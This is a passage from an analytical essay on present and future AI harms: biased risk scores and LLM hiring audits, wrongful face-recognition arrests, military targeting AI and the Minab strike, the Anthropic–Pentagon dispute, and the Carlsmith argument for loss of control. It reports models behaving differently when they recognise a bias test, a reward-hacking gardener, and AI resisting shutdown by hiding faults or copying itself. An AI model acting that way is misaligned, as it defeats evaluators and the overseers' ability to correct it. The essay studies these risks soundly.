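Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it labels high-risk reoffend (its precision), and it fails to flag 35 percent of those who reoffend (its miss rate). The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, which are 50 and 40 percent.

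| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 542 | 433 |
| People with a high-risk label who don't reoffend (40% of the row above) | 217 | 173 |
| Everyone who doesn't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A person who does not reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though every record in the example is accurate. The first group contains more reoffenders, so the program labels more of its members high-risk, and the mistaken labels fall on fewer people who do not reoffend. Better prediction narrows the gap between the two false positive rates but leaves their ratio the same. If 90 percent of the people labeled high-risk reoffended and the program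 missed 10 percent of reoffenders, the false positive rates would drop to 10 and 6.7 percent, still a ratio of one and a half to one.

This limits what can be achieved by finding the bias in the data, the remedy Giannandrea and Socher propose. In the COMPAS data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and part of that difference may be an error in the records. Chouldechova points out that the data contain arrests rather than crimes, and that American police clear only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If the police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, the true base rates are closer together, and better records would ease the conflict. But if poverty or anything else leaves a real difference, somebody would still have to choose which kind of fairness to give up, even with perfect records.

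Each choice has a drawback. For Black and white defendants to have the same false positive rate and the same precision, the program would have to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, according to Chouldechova. A court could instead set a different high-risk cut-off for each group and accept a small difference in precision, which she thinks may be the best course in some cases. Two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race. Many people would call that discrimination too, and data can't settle whether they are right.

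Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica's reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year COMPAS sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. COMPAS also did badly on its developer's own test when used to compare men and women. Of people in the top risk category, 61 percent of men but only 47.5 percent of women reoffended. Northpointe, the developer, sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

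### Language models as recruiters

Much recent research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because employers increasingly use them to sort job applications. Auditors test the models with a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in whether the name suggests a Black or a white applicant. Results for human employers provide a baseline. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, in which applications with white-sounding names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names.

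Early audits of language models found a similar or worse bias. In 2024, University of Washington researchers had three models rank résumés. The models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and never favoured a Black man's name over a white man's. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a larger audit of about 360,000 résumés, in which Black men also scored lower.

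Newer models often favour Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications and asked whether to offer each applicant a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine of them favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3 points, and most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid prejudice. That is plausible, but a single old model is weak evidence for a change between generations. Favouring Black or female applicants is still algorithmic bias, because it puts other applicants at a disadvantage.

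An audit that looks only at hiring can miss bias in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé and rated her as better qualified. They still recommended paying her less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for him.

Small changes to a test can also reveal bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an order to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the instruction. Models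 also responded to the name of a historically Black college, so hiding applicants' names would not be enough. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding grounds for the biased choices.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal workings. They compared a model's average internal activity for Black and white applicants, took the difference as the direction that represents race, and shifted the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along it. After they did the same for gender, the gaps always stayed below 2.5 percent. The method requires access to a model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial chatbot don't have.

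*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) reported almost no bias in five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models received 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, which asked them to rate applicants, give a yes or no, or rank four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of comparisons. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as race or more, and the effect always favoured whoever came first.

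The models may have shown less bias because they recognised the test. They always ranked identical applications under different names equally, and when asked later about the purpose of the request, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Their hiring rankings ruled out a penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to do so. They also used very short prompts, so their result does not cover the realistic settings in which Karvonen and Marks found large gaps.

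Employers often answer that a person makes the final decision. The University of Washington (2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people, who chose among equally qualified candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white men at equal rates. When the recommendations were moderately biased, they followed them, whichever group was favored. When the bias was severe, they still followed them about 90 percent of the time. The participants were online volunteers, and professional recruiters might resist more. Still, human reviewers can't be relied on to correct a machine's bias, and their involvement may even make biased decisions seem legitimate.

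### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may provide better evidence about real applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its hiring system rejected him 80 to 100 times. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let others go ahead. The central allegation now is disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages certain groups whether or not anyone intended it. Workday denies this, saying its tools assess only qualifications and its customers make the hiring decisions.

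In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the bar at this stage is low and a court examines the evidence more strictly later. In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the remaining claims, including one that the software penalises gaps in employment, which may reflect illness or disability. This ruling decided only which claims could continue, as the lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress, although some reports said that she had given a class action the go-ahead. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

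By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On November 10, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the group's members. It also argued that the case covers three different features, which each employer switches on and configures for itself. The hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

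Workday's objection is self-interested, but the difficulty is real. Rejected applicants don't know whether a program scored their applications or how it scored anyone else's. After three years of litigation, the two sides still disagree about who was exposed to the software, let alone who was denied a job because of it.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Victims are easier to identify when police arrest the wrong person. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She lost her home, her car and her belongings. Her lawsuit alleges that a Fargo detective relied on a face match without checking it, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The harm depended on how police used the software's mistaken match. Police in neighbouring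 West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

Robert Dillon's case in Florida is similar. Police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, after a facial recognition program listed him as a possible match for a figure in grainy footage. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports his lawyers' claim that the investigating officer left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application.

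Courts have begun to respond. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The case has not gone to trial, but the ruling gives other officers a reason to look for more evidence before making an arrest.

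Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States by September 2026. The true number is probably higher. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told reporters that some police deliberately keep no record of their use of AI. A lawsuit against the police in Reno, Nevada, alleges thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. An officer mistook the plaintiff, Jason Killinger, for a man banned from a casino and arrested him, although Killinger was carrying several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer later testified that Killinger's arrest should never have happened, but the figure of thousands remains an allegation.

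A face-recognition program that erred equally often for everyone would still lead to some wrongful arrests, so a wrongful arrest alone isn't evidence of bias. But most of the Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested because of such errors are Black, according to Biometric Update. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found signs of bias when it tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. In one-to-one comparisons, many falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though better algorithms may have narrowed that gap since. Researchers can't work out from 16 cases alone how much more likely a Black person is to be wrongfully arrested, because they would also need to know how many searches the police run and on whom.

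### What remains uncounted

The Dutch state has a count of its victims largely because it had to compensate them. Such totals are rare elsewhere, partly because bias shows up only when many people are compared, and the companies hold the records. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the University of Washington experiment, says it is "almost impossible" to get real hiring data. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of some hiring tools, but an audit that compares selection rates doesn't show who would have got the job without the software.

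It is also often unclear whether the software is worse than the people it replaces. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical risk scores predict reoffending more accurately than professionals do, but more accurate predictions can still be unfair. In hiring, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is slightly larger than the 1.6 points for human employers, but the comparison is rough because a two-point gap matters much more when one applicant in fifteen gets a callback than when half of them do. Experiments with people can also mislead. The online volunteers in the University of Washington experiment showed little bias on their own, whereas real employers who didn't know they were being tested showed clear bias.

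Comparing the average bias of people and software also misses how often the same applicant is rejected. Someone turned down by a prejudiced manager can apply to another firm, where the manager may be fairer. But many employers can use the same program, and Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. If a widely used program is biased and employers set it up in the same way, the same applicant may be rejected repeatedly, even if the program is no more biased than the average manager.

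Finally, it is hard to work out from a disparity in a test how many people are harmed. If a screening program's callback rate were two percentage points lower for one group, a million applications from that group would produce about 20,000 fewer callbacks. This estimate assumes that employers use the program as the auditors did and follow its recommendations, and many of those 20,000 applicants would not have got the job anyway. The estimate could also be too low, since most audits signal race only through names and would miss a program that marks applicants down for their dialect or a year of illness. Even Obermeyer and colleagues, who had real patients' records, could estimate how many more Black patients should have qualified for extra care, but not how many became sicker without it.

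## Are autonomous weapons still further off than biased decisions?

Nobody can count the people biased hiring programs have rejected. In war, investigators can usually count the dead, but they often can't establish what part software played in the deaths. Armed forces already use AI to find and rank targets, and a few weapons have long been able to pick a target and fire without anyone's approval. There is much less evidence that an AI-guided weapon has ever chosen and killed a person on its own.

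### Where autonomy begins

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on or launches it, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The user does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

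The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sets its policy on autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and could stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

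The wording about groups leaves room for dispute. Suppose an officer sees a column of tanks and launches a missile that flies to the area, searches for tanks and hits the first one it finds. The officer selected the group, so the Pentagon could class the missile as semi-autonomous. But the officer didn't choose which tank to hit or when to hit it, so the ICRC could call the same missile autonomous.

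| System | Who picks the target | Who decides on the strike | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting support system | Software proposes, a person chooses | A person | Maven, which US forces used in Iran |
| Weapon with terminal guidance | A person | A person, before software steers the last stretch | Some attack drones in Ukraine |
| Supervised autonomous weapon | Software | Software, unless an operator stops it | Ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles |
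| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | Software | Software | A drone that hunts for targets out of radio contact |

Navies have had autonomous guns for decades, and the ICRC regards landmines as a crude kind of autonomous weapon. In that sense, autonomous weapons are much older than software that screens job applicants. The guns cause little alarm because they fire at missiles, usually over open water. Landmines are far more alarming because they can't distinguish a soldier from a child, and most countries have banned the kind that people set off. AI could also allow a weapon to move through a town and search for people to attack.

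Human approval can also mean very little. Participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment usually followed even a severely biased AI. An officer who approves a strike within seconds, knowing only what is on the screen, still makes the decision, so the software remains a targeting support system. But the result may hardly differ from letting the software decide. A drone that requires its operator to confirm each attack may need only a change of settings to attack without confirmation, and it is hard to tell from the wreckage which setting was on.

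Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that they be rigorously tested and that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that the directive is internal policy rather than law, so the Pentagon could change it without a vote in Congress. She adds that neither policy nor law yet adequately addresses the harm that targeting support systems may do to civilians.

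### Libya and Ukraine

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described how forces allied to the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The pursuing forces used armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors, among these weapons and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. It wrote that users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

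The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while operating by itself, although many news reports described the incident as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The panel also did not make clear how it knew which mode the users had chosen. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button, though he had an obvious commercial reason to say so. The panel's report is good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but weak evidence that it chose its own targets there.

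Autonomy has spread in Ukraine because both armies jam the radio signals that connect small attack drones to their pilots, and the signal tends to fail near the target, where the drone flies low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen while the link still works. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video feed. A person has selected the target, so this is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

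The makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist in 2023 that it had attacked targets on a small scale without an operator. That claim relies on the company's word, and a start-up in a war has reason to promote its product. Still, a drone that can follow a tank through the last few hundred metres already has some of the technology it needs to find one, so the step from terminal guidance to an autonomous weapon is smaller technically than legally. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports similar concerns about weapons in Sudan and the Middle East, and notes that the degree of human oversight varies by system.

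### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli software system that classifies people and is not itself a weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked about 37,000 of them as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

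If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This figure doesn't measure deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours whom no system had marked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military therefore agrees that the system exists but disputes what it did and how carefully people checked its output. The consistent accounts of six sources are substantial evidence, but outsiders can't audit the records. Lavender's structure resembles that of the risk-scoring systems that courts and tax offices use.

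### From Google's drone footage to a school in Minab

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google joined that September without announcing it, as emails leaked to reporters in 2018 showed. When John Giannandrea's interview about biased data appeared in October, Google was already helping the US military analyse drone footage.

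This is consistent with his remarks, since he was comparing bias with superintelligence and Google said that its work on Maven was for non-offensive purposes. But readers who followed the headline and forgot about killer robots, in the sense of autonomous weapons, would have done so just as Google began to supply a technology that such weapons need. Thousands of employees protested when they found out. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and Maven continued without it.

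By 2026 US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The system included Anthropic's Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

On February 28, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

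The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March 11 New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

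Accounts of how the school became a target are fairly consistent. It stood on land that once belonged to a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The database's replacement is years late.

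Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, adds AI to this account. More than two dozen current and former US officials, all unnamed, described a "cascade of preventable failures", according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. They blamed old data, a rushed target list, cuts to the teams that protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says humans make the final decisions about what to strike and when.

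On September 17, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts, reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in the attack. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that US forces had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, failed to verify it, and attacked despite knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The experts called this recklessness, which is worse than negligence. They also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so a stray shot aimed at the neighbouring base doesn't explain the deaths.

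The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the remarks quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they criticise the Human Rights Council, which commissioned the report, but don't address the report's account of the school. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. The attack could still have been reckless, and the mission doesn't accuse anyone of wanting to kill children. Central Command does deny carrying out a second strike that the mission attributes to the United States, which killed 22 civilians at a sports centre in Lamerd.

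It is harder to say whether the school would have been safe without Maven. The false entry was older than the AI, and The Decoder notes that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years out of date. AI probably sped up the targeting. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a longer list leaves less time to question each entry. But planners can divide the work and begin before a war starts, so that total does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The former officials who spoke to Bloomberg may also have preferred to blame software for people's decisions.

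The report that a commander was at the site might have seemed more credible because the database already listed the building as military. If that report prompted the strike, however, Maven's ranking of targets mattered less than the press accounts suggest. The Pentagon's unpublished findings could show what prompted the strike and whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

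### Does a human decision make it a different danger?

These cases support the claim that military AI is already causing harm. A column in Common Dreams calls AI "an accessory to mass murder" and complains that the strike on Minab received less attention than warnings about rogue machines. It also cites a CNN report that an analyst at US special operations command, working with AI, produced an urgent warning that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons system. Military leaders scrambled jets and assembled a team to seize the ship before they discovered that the warning was false. If the report is right, a false claim from ordinary AI software could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, a catastrophic risk that requires neither an autonomous weapon nor a superintelligence.

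Defenders of the distinction can answer that nearly all the documented deaths involve a human decision. People used Lavender to help choose whom to attack, people approved the strike on Minab, and pilots in Ukraine mark the target before the software takes over. If so, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected the children in Minab, and the remedies are ordinary ones, such as connected databases, compulsory vetting and enough staff to carry it out.

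The point about remedies is right, but it can't show that military AI is further off than bias. People also made the final decision in most of the cases that make bias a present harm, including the wrongful arrests and the Dutch benefits affair. If a wrongful arrest can be a harm of AI even when a detective was involved, an officer's involvement doesn't rule out the same for a wrongful strike. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer drew a similar connection for semi-autonomous weapons and saw a familiar danger in the Minab strike.

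By the same standard, targeting support systems are no further off than biased decisions, and a single strike can do far more harm. The technology for autonomous weapons that hunt people is available, but whether they have been used is less certain. The claims that they have come from a UN panel that gave few details and from a company with a commercial interest in selling drones.

Some soldiers and engineers expect more autonomy to save civilian lives. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot feels neither fear nor a wish for revenge, and that it can hold its fire in doubtful cases because it does not need to protect itself. The United States similarly argued at the UN talks in 2018 that autonomous functions could make strikes more accurate. A weapon that monitors its target until the last second might also abort an attack if children come into view.

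Minab gives this argument some support. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful entries for a person to check. Such software could have found the school, but correcting human work doesn't require a weapon that acts alone. The argument for autonomous weapons also depends on commanders using greater precision to hit fewer wrong targets. They might instead attack more targets in the same time, and total civilian deaths could then rise even if each strike were safer. Nobody has comparable records of strikes with and without autonomy that would show which happens. An autonomous weapon could also repeat one error across every copy, and if its recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, those groups would suffer more of the harm.

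### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was meanwhile in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

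In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

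Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made an "any lawful use" clause compulsory for AI contracts in a January 2026 strategy memorandum. The memorandum, which Rosen quotes, held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, a label previously used for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Or the Pentagon might instead treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits.

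Amodei refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth publicly barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Its rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. According to Rosen, OpenAI accepted the clause but reportedly secured a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, though the contract is not public. The war with Iran began on February 28, and US forces kept using Claude.

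The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March under two separate laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, suspended the government's measures on March 26. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). But Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other companies.

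On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply chains. The government had first suggested that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, but by August it no longer disputed that the company has no access to the model once the military installs it. Anthropic can't enforce its two restrictions by technical means, because they exist only in the contract.

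The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that Anthropic could be a risk without hostile intent, because the way it had trained Claude could itself hinder military operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate in combat. The dissenting judge thought that this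 law required malice too.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that a military mission depends on. This concern is serious, because a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do. It would justify choosing another supplier, which Lin never prevented. It is a weaker justification for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth had done.

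Lin's ruling still blocks the first designation, while the second remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

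The dispute shows that Anthropic considered putting Claude in charge of weapons a near enough prospect to forbid, and that Amodei thought the model unfit for it. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon intended this use, since Hegseth's stated objection was to a supplier having a veto. Neither restriction would have barred the use of Claude to propose targets in Minab for people to approve, because that is not autonomous warfare.

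### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under the compromise, a group of government experts has two years to draft a text. The group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, so the outcome could be a treaty or a set of non-binding promises.

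Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews. It pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly resolution a month earlier. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign said the result had been weakened.

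Nakamitsu's optimism has some basis, since drafting a text forces governments to say what they would accept. But opponents still have a veto, and some of them are fighting wars or selling the weapons. Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would not bind countries that stayed out, but it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

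Even the ICRC's stricter proposal would prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict the rest. Lavender and Maven would fall outside those rules as long as a person approves each strike. To cover them, negotiators would have to set how much time and information that person must have, and the governments that resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons have given no sign that they want to go that far.

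## Has loss of control over advanced AI become a near danger?

Rules for weapons are based on the assumption that a machine does what its users tell it to do, and loss of control is the danger that it won't. In 2017 John Giannandrea saw "no technological basis" for thinking that superintelligence was imminent. Since then AI agents have taken on part of the work of building AI, and in 2026 some of them broke into other organisations' computers during tests. How much nearer these developments bring the danger depends on which steps in the argument for catastrophe they support.

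### From a faulty goal to a catastrophe

The argument starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. Swoboda and colleagues recall King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Developers face the same problem when they reward a system for something easy to measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated gardener that earned rewards for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

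The next claim, which philosophers call *instrumental convergence*, is that whatever a system's final goal, it will usually get further toward that goal with more money, computing power and information, and can make no progress once it is switched off. This is true even if the system doesn't fear death, because a program that books flights can't book any while it is off.

Finally, the system must be capable enough to resist correction. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off a rapid series of further improvements. If such a machine had a faulty goal, its developers would try to change the goal or shut the machine down. The machine would have a reason to stop them, because either step would interfere with its goal, and it might be able to do so, for instance by hiding the fault or copying itself elsewhere.

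The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this into six claims about the years up to 2070, which Thorstad restates:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people.
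5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the earlier ones, which a calculation like Andrew Ng's requires. In his remark, Giannandrea disputes only the first claim, and only for the near future.

### How long a task can AI finish?

Much of the evidence on that first claim comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people five hours, its 50 percent *time horizon* is five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

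Horizons have grown faster than even well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon had recently been doubling every four months. Bengio and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months over a longer period.

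The individual time horizons are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough to test it. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

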